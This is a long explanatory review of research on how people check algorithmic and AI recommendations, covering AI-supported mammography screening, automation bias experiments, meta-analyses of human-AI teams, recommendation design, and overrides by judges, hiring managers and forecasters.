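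In MASAI, another Swedish trial, the algorithm scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and this score determined how many radiologists would read it. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The algorithm also gave the radiologists advice on the images. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The algorithm therefore replaced the second reader for examinations scored 1 to 9.

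The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two procedures. Radiologists working with the algorithm found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and had 44% fewer readings to do. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that didn't detect them and before the next one is due:

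| Result | With the algorithm | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with the algorithm, a difference of about 11 women in a trial of this size. The researchers designed the trial to test whether the algorithm was clearly worse on this measure. It was not, but the result doesn't establish that it was better. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

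Most of that increase comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The algorithm group had about 1.4 more of these per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, however, an expert panel argues that finding the additional cancers is a genuine benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

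The algorithm both triaged the images and advised the radiologists, so MASAI can't show which of these made the difference. The second reading may have been more useful because it was reserved for the riskiest images, or the advice may have helped radiologists see things they would otherwise have missed. Only the second explanation would be an effect of advice, and a trial could measure that effect only if some radiologists got the same triage without the advice. The comparison group also didn't get advice from a colleague in the form the algorithm gave it, so the trial compares two ways of organising screening rather than two advisers.

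The software has also changed since the trial. In a Norwegian comparison, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with an older one. Under MASAI's rule, fewer women with these cancers would now have only one radiologist look at their images. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, the cases that screening had missed.

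Across many programmes, the advantage of AI is smaller than in MASAI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million screenings in which an algorithm replaced a reader, sorted the images or advised the radiologists. Programmes with AI found about as many cancers as those with standard double reading (ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07) and called back about as many women. Some of the studies were retrospective. Combining old readings with an algorithm's scores can show what the two would have flagged, but not how a radiologist would have reacted to the algorithm's advice.

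## How carefully people check a recommendation

A common worry about human review is that people check an algorithm less carefully than they would check a colleague. Researchers have measured how carefully people check advice in four ways:

- how long they spend on a recommendation
- how often they change it
- how far they change it
- whether they change wrong recommendations more than right ones

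A reviewer can score high on the first three without improving anything. Suppose an adviser makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right, and two reviewers each change 20 of them. One mostly changes wrong recommendations, while the other picks at random:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 92% |
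| Random | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 68% |

The two reviewers made the same number of changes and may have spent the same time on them, but their final accuracy differed by 24 percentage points.

On yes-or-no questions, a reviewer raises accuracy only by changing more wrong recommendations than right ones. Changing a larger share of the wrong ones isn't enough. Suppose an adviser is right on 80 of 100 questions. A reviewer who changes 6 of the 20 wrong recommendations (30%) and 14 of the 80 right ones (17.5%) can spot some mistakes, but lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%. To raise accuracy with this adviser, a reviewer must be more than four times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one. When the answer is a number, the reviewer must also change it in the right direction and not too far.

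Sele and Chugunova's participants changed 63% of the recommendations but were slightly less likely to change those with large errors. Someone can doubt an answer without looking it up, or look it up and still follow it, so *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance.

### Mistakes that a reviewer could notice

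Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether 44 physicians in Pakistan could detect mistakes planted in a language model's advice. *Trust or Verify?* describes the design, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the patients.

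Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

These averages cover all six patients, but ChatGPT's advice contained errors for only three of them. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the share of correct first choices for the affected patients by about 29 percentage points, to roughly 62%. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

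Correct advice probably raised the scores of the group that received it, so the errors in the other group's advice may not account for the whole gap. The trial can't separate these effects because no group worked without ChatGPT. It also had no human adviser, so it can't show whether the physicians would have caught more of the same errors in a colleague's advice.

Experience makes people better at rejecting wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

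| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so experience made a difference almost only when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists believed all the suggestions came from an AI, so this experiment doesn't compare AI advice with human advice either.

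A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every mistake, so we also need to know how often people reject correct advice. *EduPanel* (2026) measured this with a system of three language-model agents that grades teaching videos. Experts checked the system's ratings, some of which had planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The experts caught larger errors more often, with 55% of those off by 4 points caught compared with 29% of those off by 2.

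The experts clearly had some ability to tell good ratings from bad ones. But if they had been reviewing yes-or-no recommendations and had reversed every one they objected to, they would have improved accuracy only when more than about 18% of the recommendations were wrong. With 10 wrong recommendations in 100, for example, they would have corrected about 4 of them but also reversed 9 correct ones.

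The experts also rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the system's. *EduPanel* contrasts this with their ability to detect errors, but an expert who notices a mistake in the system's rating has no reason to change their own. The experts checked only the AI's ratings, so the results don't show how well they would have checked another expert's.

### Shorter consideration with explanations

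People may spend less time on advice because they are careless, or because the advice is easier to check. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues studied this with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, according to *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (Radiological Society of North America, 2024). Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some advice came with a local explanation, such as a box around the suspicious part of the image. The rest came with a global explanation, which showed similar images from earlier patients.

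| Advice | Accuracy, local explanation | Accuracy, global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The physicians spent less time considering advice that came with a local explanation. Paul Yi, one of the senior authors, says they tended to trust such advice more quickly, whether or not it was right, and warns of automation bias.

However, compared with global explanations, local ones raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was correct and lowered it by only 2.5 points when it was wrong. If the AI were right 75% of the time, physicians would be right in about 75.5% of cases with local explanations and 70.5% with global ones, so they would make better decisions in less time. Local explanations would make them less accurate overall only if the AI were wrong more than three-quarters of the time. The experiment had no human adviser, so we don't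 know whether a box drawn by a colleague would have had the same effect.

### Less effort with a better algorithm

It can also be reasonable to check a good adviser less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a reviewer who can either accept an algorithm's judgement or make an effort to find the right answer. Suppose the effort is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. If the algorithm's judgement has a 75% chance of being right, the reviewer should check it, because checking raises the chance to 100%. If it has an 85% chance, checking would add only 15 points, so the reviewer does better to accept it. The final decision is then always right with the worse algorithm, but right only 85% of the time with the better one.

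This example depends on the model's assumption that checking always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua assumes this for simplicity and argues that the same tension exists if checking merely improves accuracy. But if checking made the reviewer right only 80% of the time, the better algorithm would lead to more accurate decisions in this example.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters. Each of them read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a software job, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at maths. The recruiters worked with either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They had to click on each part of an application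 to read it, so Dell'Acqua could measure their effort by clicks as well as time.

The first 12 applications were for practice. On the other 32, recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time per application than those with the 85% AI, clicked more often and followed the recommendations less. They were also significantly more accurate on a 10-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Their yes-or-no decisions alone were slightly more accurate, but not significantly so.

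In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from the paper's regressions that the recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the AI that was 75% accurate, and 74.4% with the AI that was 85% accurate. Recruiters with the better AI therefore lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy by overriding it, so they must have rejected at least 11 correct recommendations in every 100. This is hard to describe as falling asleep at the wheel, because a recruiter who accepted every recommendation without reading the application would have been right 85% of the time.

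Dell'Acqua estimates that following the 85% AI more often lowered accuracy. But the estimate comes from comparing the groups with the 75% and 85% AIs, and those groups also saw different recommendations and put in different amounts of effort.

Collins also objects that the instructions described the two AIs in different words, which could have affected both effort and accuracy. Recruiters with the 85% AI read that it had been performing "very well" and had made "a few mistakes", while those with the 75% AI read "well" and "some mistakes". The company was "very pleased" with the candidates in one version and "pleased" in the other. Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect and that some of these words may have caused the difference. If so, an employer could use the better AI and describe it less enthusiastically. Testing this would require repeating the experiment and varying the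 wording separately from the AI's accuracy.

He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear again, because its p-value was only just below 0.05. He is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

The experiment had no human adviser, but Dell'Acqua's model doesn't depend on the adviser being a machine. Under the model, a reviewer advised by an excellent colleague would have the same incentive to stop checking.

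### Comparisons with human advice

Few experiments have measured how carefully people check both kinds of advice, and their results differ. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, physicians were about equally likely to reject a wrong diagnosis whether it was labeled as algorithmic or human. In Bogert and colleagues' crowd-counting task, people reduced the weight they gave to bad advice slightly more when they thought it came from an algorithm. In Nahar and colleagues' study, participants took longer and were better at spotting fallacies in comments they thought an AI had written, which suggests that they read those comments more carefully.

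A field experiment on advertising suggests the opposite. People created adverts with either an AI agent or another person. Those who worked with the AI delegated 17% more work to their partner and made 62% fewer direct edits to the text. They may have checked the text less, but their text was also better than what two people wrote together, so it may have needed fewer corrections.

Dell'Acqua cites his earlier videogame research, which suggests that people may make less effort with an AI partner than with a human one because they mistrust the AI. In his model, by contrast, people relax because the AI is good. The earlier research also concerns teamwork in a game, where making less effort doesn't mean accepting more wrong advice.

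People may therefore check an algorithm's recommendations less than a colleague's in some jobs, but these experiments don't establish that this is generally true. An experiment could show this only if it gave people the same mistakes labeled as an algorithm's and as a colleague's, recorded the time they spent checking, and counted how many wrong and right recommendations they rejected.

### Judging before seeing the advice

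Researchers have tried several ways to make people check recommendations more carefully. Their experiments used advice from algorithms or AI, so they can't show whether these methods would help people review a colleague's advice.

One method is to ask people for their own judgement first. Ujué Agudo and colleagues tested it in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements from three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half of the participants rated each case before they saw the AI's assessment, and then confirmed or changed the assessment. The others did these two steps in the opposite order. In the third case, the shares of correct answers were as follows:

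| Step | Own judgement first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, without the AI's assessment on the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first were 66.2% accurate before they saw the AI's wrong assessment, so the gap in the top row shows how much the AI misled the other group. Judging first gave people little protection. Once they had seen the assessment too, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly higher than the other group's 34.2%.

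Of the 150 participants, 25 accepted the AI's wrong assessment and 58 gave the right answer, so the other 67 must have chosen "medium". Although 83% of participants changed the wrong recommendation, only 39% gave the right answer, which shows that the number of changes can be a poor measure of accuracy.

Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people and nine cases whose evidence was clearer. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. After confirming or changing the AI's assessments, 31.3% of the people who had judged the cases before seeing those assessments got all three right, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the assessments first.

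Other researchers have had more success with asking people to make their own judgment before they see the advice. Green and Chen's participants were most accurate when they made an estimate before seeing the risk assessment. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who answered before seeing it were more accurate and followed it less than people who saw it first.

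A first judgement can also make people too reluctant to accept good advice. In data analysed by *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people who disagreed with an AI rejected its advice 80% of the time when it was wrong, but they were also unlikely to change their minds when it was right. The paper compares this with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge a case independently, and a second person makes the final decision when they disagree. These tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time. The procedure was still more accurate overall, because the AI was right in 77% of cases and the tiebreakers tended to confirm its correct answers.

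### Incentives and warnings

People may also check advice more carefully when they have something at stake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested this with 863 participants, some of whom saw wrong AI advice. The wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points when participants had nothing at stake and by about 11 points when they did (p = 0.026 for the difference).

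The stakes made almost no difference to people who had no AI advice, so the stakes seem to have made people more careful with the advice rather than better at the questions. But the wrong advice still did considerable harm. People with AI advice were also less willing to say they didn't know, and the stakes had no detectable effect on this problem.

General warnings may also help. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. The warning worked about equally well whether the AI raised false alarms or missed cases. However, the participants weren't medical professionals and may not have seen one kind of error as worse than the other.

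A warning is more useful if it also shows people where to look for errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the patients contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light that rated its advice on each patient, based on an average from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

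The traffic light may have helped by giving the physicians new information about which recommendations were wrong, even if they didn't examine the advice any more closely. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, because the same physicians saw both.

### Comparing one's own accuracy with the algorithm's

Someone who knows how accurate they are can save their effort for the cases where they are likely to do better than the algorithm. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, tested whether people do this. Their participants, Australian psychology students, judged whether dots on a screen were moving left or right. On their own, they were right about 95% of the time when the task was easy and 52% when it was hard. They could ask for a recommendation from an algorithm, and knew that it was right 70% of the time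 on both kinds of task. The best strategy was therefore to ignore it on the easy tasks and follow it on the hard ones:

| Strategy | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the algorithm | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Never follow the algorithm | 95% | 52% | 73.5% |
| Follow it only on hard tasks | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Students' actual results in the last experiment | 93% | 64% | 79% |

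The students came fairly close to the best strategy. They rarely asked for help with easy tasks, and when they did, they usually accepted correct recommendations and rejected wrong ones. On hard tasks, they agreed with at least 83% of the recommendations they had asked for, whether right or wrong. That was sensible, because they had almost no way to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

Participants' main mistake was asking for help too rarely on hard tasks. Practising on hard tasks helped somewhat. In one experiment, students who had tried hard tasks during training, and seen how badly they did, later asked for a recommendation on 40% of the hard tasks, compared with 30% among students who had practised only on easy ones.

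In the last experiment, Liang and colleagues told some students that they could get 70% of the hard tasks right by using the algorithm. After each round, these students also saw how much better or worse they would have done by always following it on hard tasks. They asked for help on 56% of the hard tasks and the other students on 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. All the students could earn an extra $3 by getting more than 65% of the hard tasks right in at least two of the six rounds. The students given this information passed 65% in more rounds on average (4.2 compared with 3.3), but just as many of the other students earned the money.

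Some people may not want to rely on an algorithm even when they know it is better. Liang and colleagues describe an older experiment by Arkes and colleagues, in which participants used school grades to judge which students had received honours. They had a simple rule that was right 70% of the time, and some read that people who try to beat it usually do much worse. Most participants departed from the rule anyway and did worse than if they had followed it, especially when they got feedback on their answers. Several of Liang and colleagues' own students said they wanted to compete with the algorithm and saw its recommendations as a crutch.

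## Reviewed recommendations compared with unreviewed ones

Even if people checked an algorithm's advice as carefully as a colleague's, the checking might not improve it. In Sele and Chugunova's maths task, review slightly increased the average error, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Many other experiments allow the same comparison for algorithms, but few do for human advisers.

### Average results across experiments

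*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

Their main comparison is between the combination and whichever of the two did better alone. It is not a comparison with human advice, so the meta-analysis can't provide a source difference. A supplement also compares the combination with the AI alone, which comes closest to the effect of review. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with positive values in favour of the combination:

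| Comparison | All experiments | AI better alone | Person better alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination and person alone | +0.64 | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| Combination and AI alone | +0.30 | −0.53 | +2.20 |
| Combination and the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | +0.46 |

On average, people did better with an AI than without one, but worse than the better of the two would have done alone (−0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The average advantage over the AI alone, 0.30, could be due to chance. It also isn't very informative, because it combines 249 effect sizes from tasks where the AI was better, in which review did harm, with 121 from tasks where people were better, in which review helped a great deal. The middle column is the relevant one for an organisation that adopts an algorithm because it outperforms its staff.

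The 2.20 in the right-hand column is too high an estimate of what reviewers achieve by correcting an AI, because people who are much better than an AI at a task can beat it by ignoring its advice. The 0.40 above it is a better guide to what reviewers gained from having the advice.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which people did several tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so human review made the final decisions 4 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was 17 points better than the AI alone. Ignoring the AI would have gained 8 of those points, and the other 9 came from combining its answers with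 their own.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This seems plausible for the hotel reviews, where people working alone did little better than chance, so they had little basis for judging who was right when they disagreed with the AI. But the meta-analysis can't test this explanation because it compares different tasks, and people and the AI may simply have made different mistakes on the bird task.

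Review did the most harm when the answer was a number. In those tasks, the human-AI combination was 0.77 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, although this estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes. With yes-or-no answers, the combination was 0.17 standard deviations worse, a difference that could be due to chance. This may be because people can adjust a number slightly without a good reason, whereas changing a yes to a no means rejecting the recommendation outright.

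Comparing reviewed decisions with the better of people or the AI alone is also somewhat harsh. When the two are about equally good, one will score higher partly by luck, which makes the standard slightly too high. An organisation may not know in advance which is better. Most of the experiments measured average performance, so a reviewer who prevents a few very serious mistakes while making many small ones would look worse than they are.

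*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the meta-analysis for generative AI. In the October 2026 version, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Without eight outlying experiments, the second difference shrinks to 0.20 but remains statistically significant. The studies are almost entirely different from those in the first meta-analysis, so they confirm the pattern fairly independently.

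AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The results cover speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and "working together" with a chatbot can involve much more than reviewing its recommendation.

Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, come with a measurement of how the AI performed alone. Most experiments on generative AI therefore can't show whether people improved on its output.

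### Knowing something the algorithm doesn't

A reviewer who has the same facts as a good algorithm can improve its recommendations only by using those facts better. Improving them is easier for a reviewer who has information the algorithm lacks, as long as they change only the recommendations to which it is relevant. For example, a planner who knows that a shop is about to run a promotion should raise the sales forecast for the promoted product and leave the other forecasts alone.

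People don't seem to be good at judging when to rely on an algorithm and when to rely on their own knowledge. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. The researchers expected participants to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weights every time, whether or not they knew something useful. The experiment confirmed that people tend to do this, which the researchers call naïve advice weighting. They estimate that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

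The habit leads to opposite mistakes on different products. Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and the planner knows that one of them will be on promotion. The planner's own forecasts are 130 for the promoted product and 80 for the other, and the products actually sell 140 and 100 units:

| Forecast | Promoted product | Other product | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
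| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Planner's own forecast | 130 | 80 | 15 |
| Weight of 0.5 on the algorithm both times | 115 | 90 | 17.5 |
| Weight of 0 for the promoted product, 1 for the other | 130 | 100 | 5 |

With a constant weight of 0.5, the planner follows the algorithm too closely on the promoted product and not closely enough on the other. The selective planner in the last row also gives the algorithm an average weight of 0.5, but their error is less than a third as large. The average weight on advice, which most of the label experiments report, is therefore a poor measure of how well people use advice.

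Balakrishnan and colleagues found two ways to make people more selective. In a second experiment, they showed participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced prediction error by 25%, presumably because people could see which of their own facts the algorithm lacked. In a third experiment, they encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only based on their private information. This reduced the error by 34%.

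In an earlier paper, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) go further and suggest asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't have, instead of asking for their own forecast. The planner in the example would answer "30 more" for the promoted product and "nothing" for the other. The planner's own forecast of 80 for the second product contains a 20-unit error unrelated to private information, and this question keeps such errors out of the result. The algorithm then makes the final prediction, so this is not human review in the usual sense.

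People can also overestimate how much new information a recommendation contains. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who combines their own information with an AI's recommendation, possibly badly. The advice's benefit in this model depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. One mistake they consider is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. For example, if a recruiter and an algorithm both rate a candidate highly because of the same line in a CV, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

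People could make all of these mistakes with human advice too. A planner could average their forecast with a colleague's in every case, or forget that the colleague has read the same report. The experiments with demand forecasts had no human adviser, so they don't show whether people are more selective with human advice than with an algorithm's.

### Recommendations designed for a reviewer

Most algorithms give the recommendation that would be best if nobody reviewed it. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) argue that a designer should instead choose the recommendations that lead to the best final decisions, given how reviewers are likely to respond.

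They tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants, who each made hiring decisions about 25 fictitious applicants. Whether an applicant was good depended on their personality type, which only the algorithm could see, and on the role they were applying for, which only the participant could see. All the engineers were good, compared with 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Either piece of information alone was enough to make the right decision 76% of the time.

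The standard "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of all applicants of that type were good. The "complementary" algorithm applied the same rule but left engineers out of the calculation, on the assumption that people would hire them whatever it recommended. The two algorithms differed on only one personality type, which the complementary algorithm recommended rejecting. Two other versions made no recommendation for some types and left those decisions to the participant.

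| Recommendations | Right decisions | Decisions against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive, sometimes silent | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary, sometimes silent | 80.1% | 28.2% |

With the predictive algorithm, participants did much better than people without advice, but no better than the algorithm alone. They overrode almost 20% of its recommendations, so they must have corrected about as many mistakes as they introduced. With the complementary algorithm and both of the algorithms that sometimes gave no recommendation, participants were significantly more accurate than either people or the best algorithm working alone.

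The complementary algorithm can't be more accurate by itself than the predictive one, because the predictive one is the most accurate possible without knowing the role. Review must therefore have improved the complementary algorithm's recommendations by at least 5 percentage points. At least three in five of the participants' departures from those recommendations must have been right, compared with about half for the predictive algorithm. The most likely reason is that many of the complementary algorithm's wrong recommendations concerned engineers, and anyone who knew that the applicant was an engineer could see that they were wrong.

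This also makes the complementary algorithm riskier. If a busy manager accepted every recommendation, the company would turn away good engineers and do no better than with the predictive algorithm, and probably worse.

The experiment was also unusually favourable to review. Participants could look at a chart of the whole applicant pool and an explanation of their algorithm at any time, and they knew which fact the algorithm lacked. McLaughlin and Spiess excluded the roughly 35% of people who failed the initial comprehension questions. Even so, participants with the last algorithm in the table averaged about five mistakes in 25 decisions, while someone who used all the information rationally would have made only one.

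Designing such recommendations would be harder for a real employer, because the employer would need to know what its managers know and when they overrule an algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess propose methods for learning this from limited data, such as records of the mistakes people make without advice.

### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

An algorithm can also withhold its advice when people are likely to do better without it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online workers and the pretrial risk assessment that Green and Chen had used. Participants first estimated the chance that a defendant would violate the terms of release. A second algorithm, trained on people's estimates in an earlier experiment, then showed them the risk assessment only when it predicted that the assessment was likely to be more accurate than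 their own estimate.

They scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better:

| Advice | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.719 |
| Shown at random | 0.755 |
| Always shown | 0.770 |
| Shown when likely to help | 0.781 |
| Shown only when actually more accurate | 0.825 |
| Risk assessment alone | about 0.80 |

Selective advice worked better than constant advice, even though participants saw it for only 37% of the defendants. They accepted 74% of the advice they saw, compared with 31% when advice was always shown. Most of this increase probably came from seeing less advice rather than from better timing, because people who saw advice at random moments accepted 68% of it. But the people who saw it at random scored lower than those who always saw it, so greater acceptance alone didn't make people more accurate.

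The score of 0.825 isn't a realistic target, because Noti and Chen decided when to show the advice in that condition by using the defendants' actual behaviour after release, which no one could know at the time.

Even with selective advice, participants did worse than the risk assessment alone on squared error. Noti and Chen describe the two as comparable, and on a second measure, 1 minus the absolute error, participants did slightly better than the algorithm (0.62 compared with 0.60). But that measure rewards overconfidence. If a defendant has a 30% chance of violating the terms, predicting 30% gives an average error of 0.42, while predicting 0% gives an average error of only 0.30. Squared error doesn't have this flaw, so the first comparison is more reliable, and it supports using the risk assessment without human revision.

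A more radical version removes people from some decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied fact-checking and concluded that the best policy is to let the AI decide when it is confident and to give uncertain cases to people, along with its prediction. They found that nearly all of the benefit came from dividing up the cases, and that showing people the predictions added a negligible amount. People gave confident predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own judgement than because they distrusted the AI. The Swedish breast-screening trial also used an algorithm to direct human attention, but at least one radiologist still read every image.

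### Bail, hiring and sales forecasts

Judges, managers and planners may have information that participants in experiments lack. A judge sees how a defendant behaves in court, and a planner may have just spoken to a customer. But the effect of review is harder to measure in a workplace than in an experiment, because nobody can observe what would have happened after a different decision. None of the studies below compares reviewers of algorithmic advice with reviewers of human advice.

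In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation before making bail decisions. Nobody knows whether detained defendants would have committed an offence or missed court if released, so a judge's decision to override the algorithm and detain someone can never be proved wrong.

The researchers got around this by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, so different judges see similar defendants on average. Suppose that, among defendants with the same risk score, one judge releases 70%, of whom 14% misbehave, and another releases 85%, of whom 17% misbehave. If this trend continued, 20% would misbehave under a judge who released all of them. With an estimate like this for each score, the researchers could calculate how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had chosen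 whom to release, and compare this with the results of a judge who released the same share of defendants.

They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to use relevant private information more and react less to highly salient events. An average across all judges would hide this difference, which matters to a court that could let some judges override the algorithm more freely than others.

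The estimates depend on the trend continuing beyond the release rates the researchers could observe. The researchers also judged decisions by the defendants' misconduct, so their measure would count it as a mistake to accept a higher risk, even though a judge may have a good reason to do so, such as letting a defendant look after a sick child.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Workers stayed about 15% longer after the test was introduced, so managers seem to have made better choices with it.

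The researchers couldn't directly check whether managers improved on the test's recommendations, because they couldn't observe how long most of the rejected applicants would have stayed. Instead, they counted how often each manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was still available. If managers made exceptions because they had noticed something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have had workers who stayed at least as long. But when managers faced similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions had workers who left sooner.

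Some green applicants got a job later, after a manager had first passed them over for a yellow applicant. They tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants the manager had preferred, which is more direct evidence that the exceptions were mistakes. This evidence is incomplete because most of the applicants whom managers passed over never got a job there. The comparison between managers also doesn't show what would have happened with no exceptions, because even the managers who followed the test most closely may have made a few good exceptions.

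Sales forecasts come closest to a direct test because companies often store both the software's forecast and the planner's adjusted version, and sales figures arrive whichever one they use. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos, 2009) calculates the error of each version for more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. The main gap in the data is what sales would have been if the company had used the other forecast to stock its shelves.

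In three of the four companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy the most, while small ones often reduced it. This is probably because planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as the date of a promotion, and small ones when a figure merely looks slightly off. A change improves a forecast if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as the error. Small changes in the right direction nearly always meet this condition, so when small changes make forecasts worse, planners probably have little idea whether the forecast is too high or too low.

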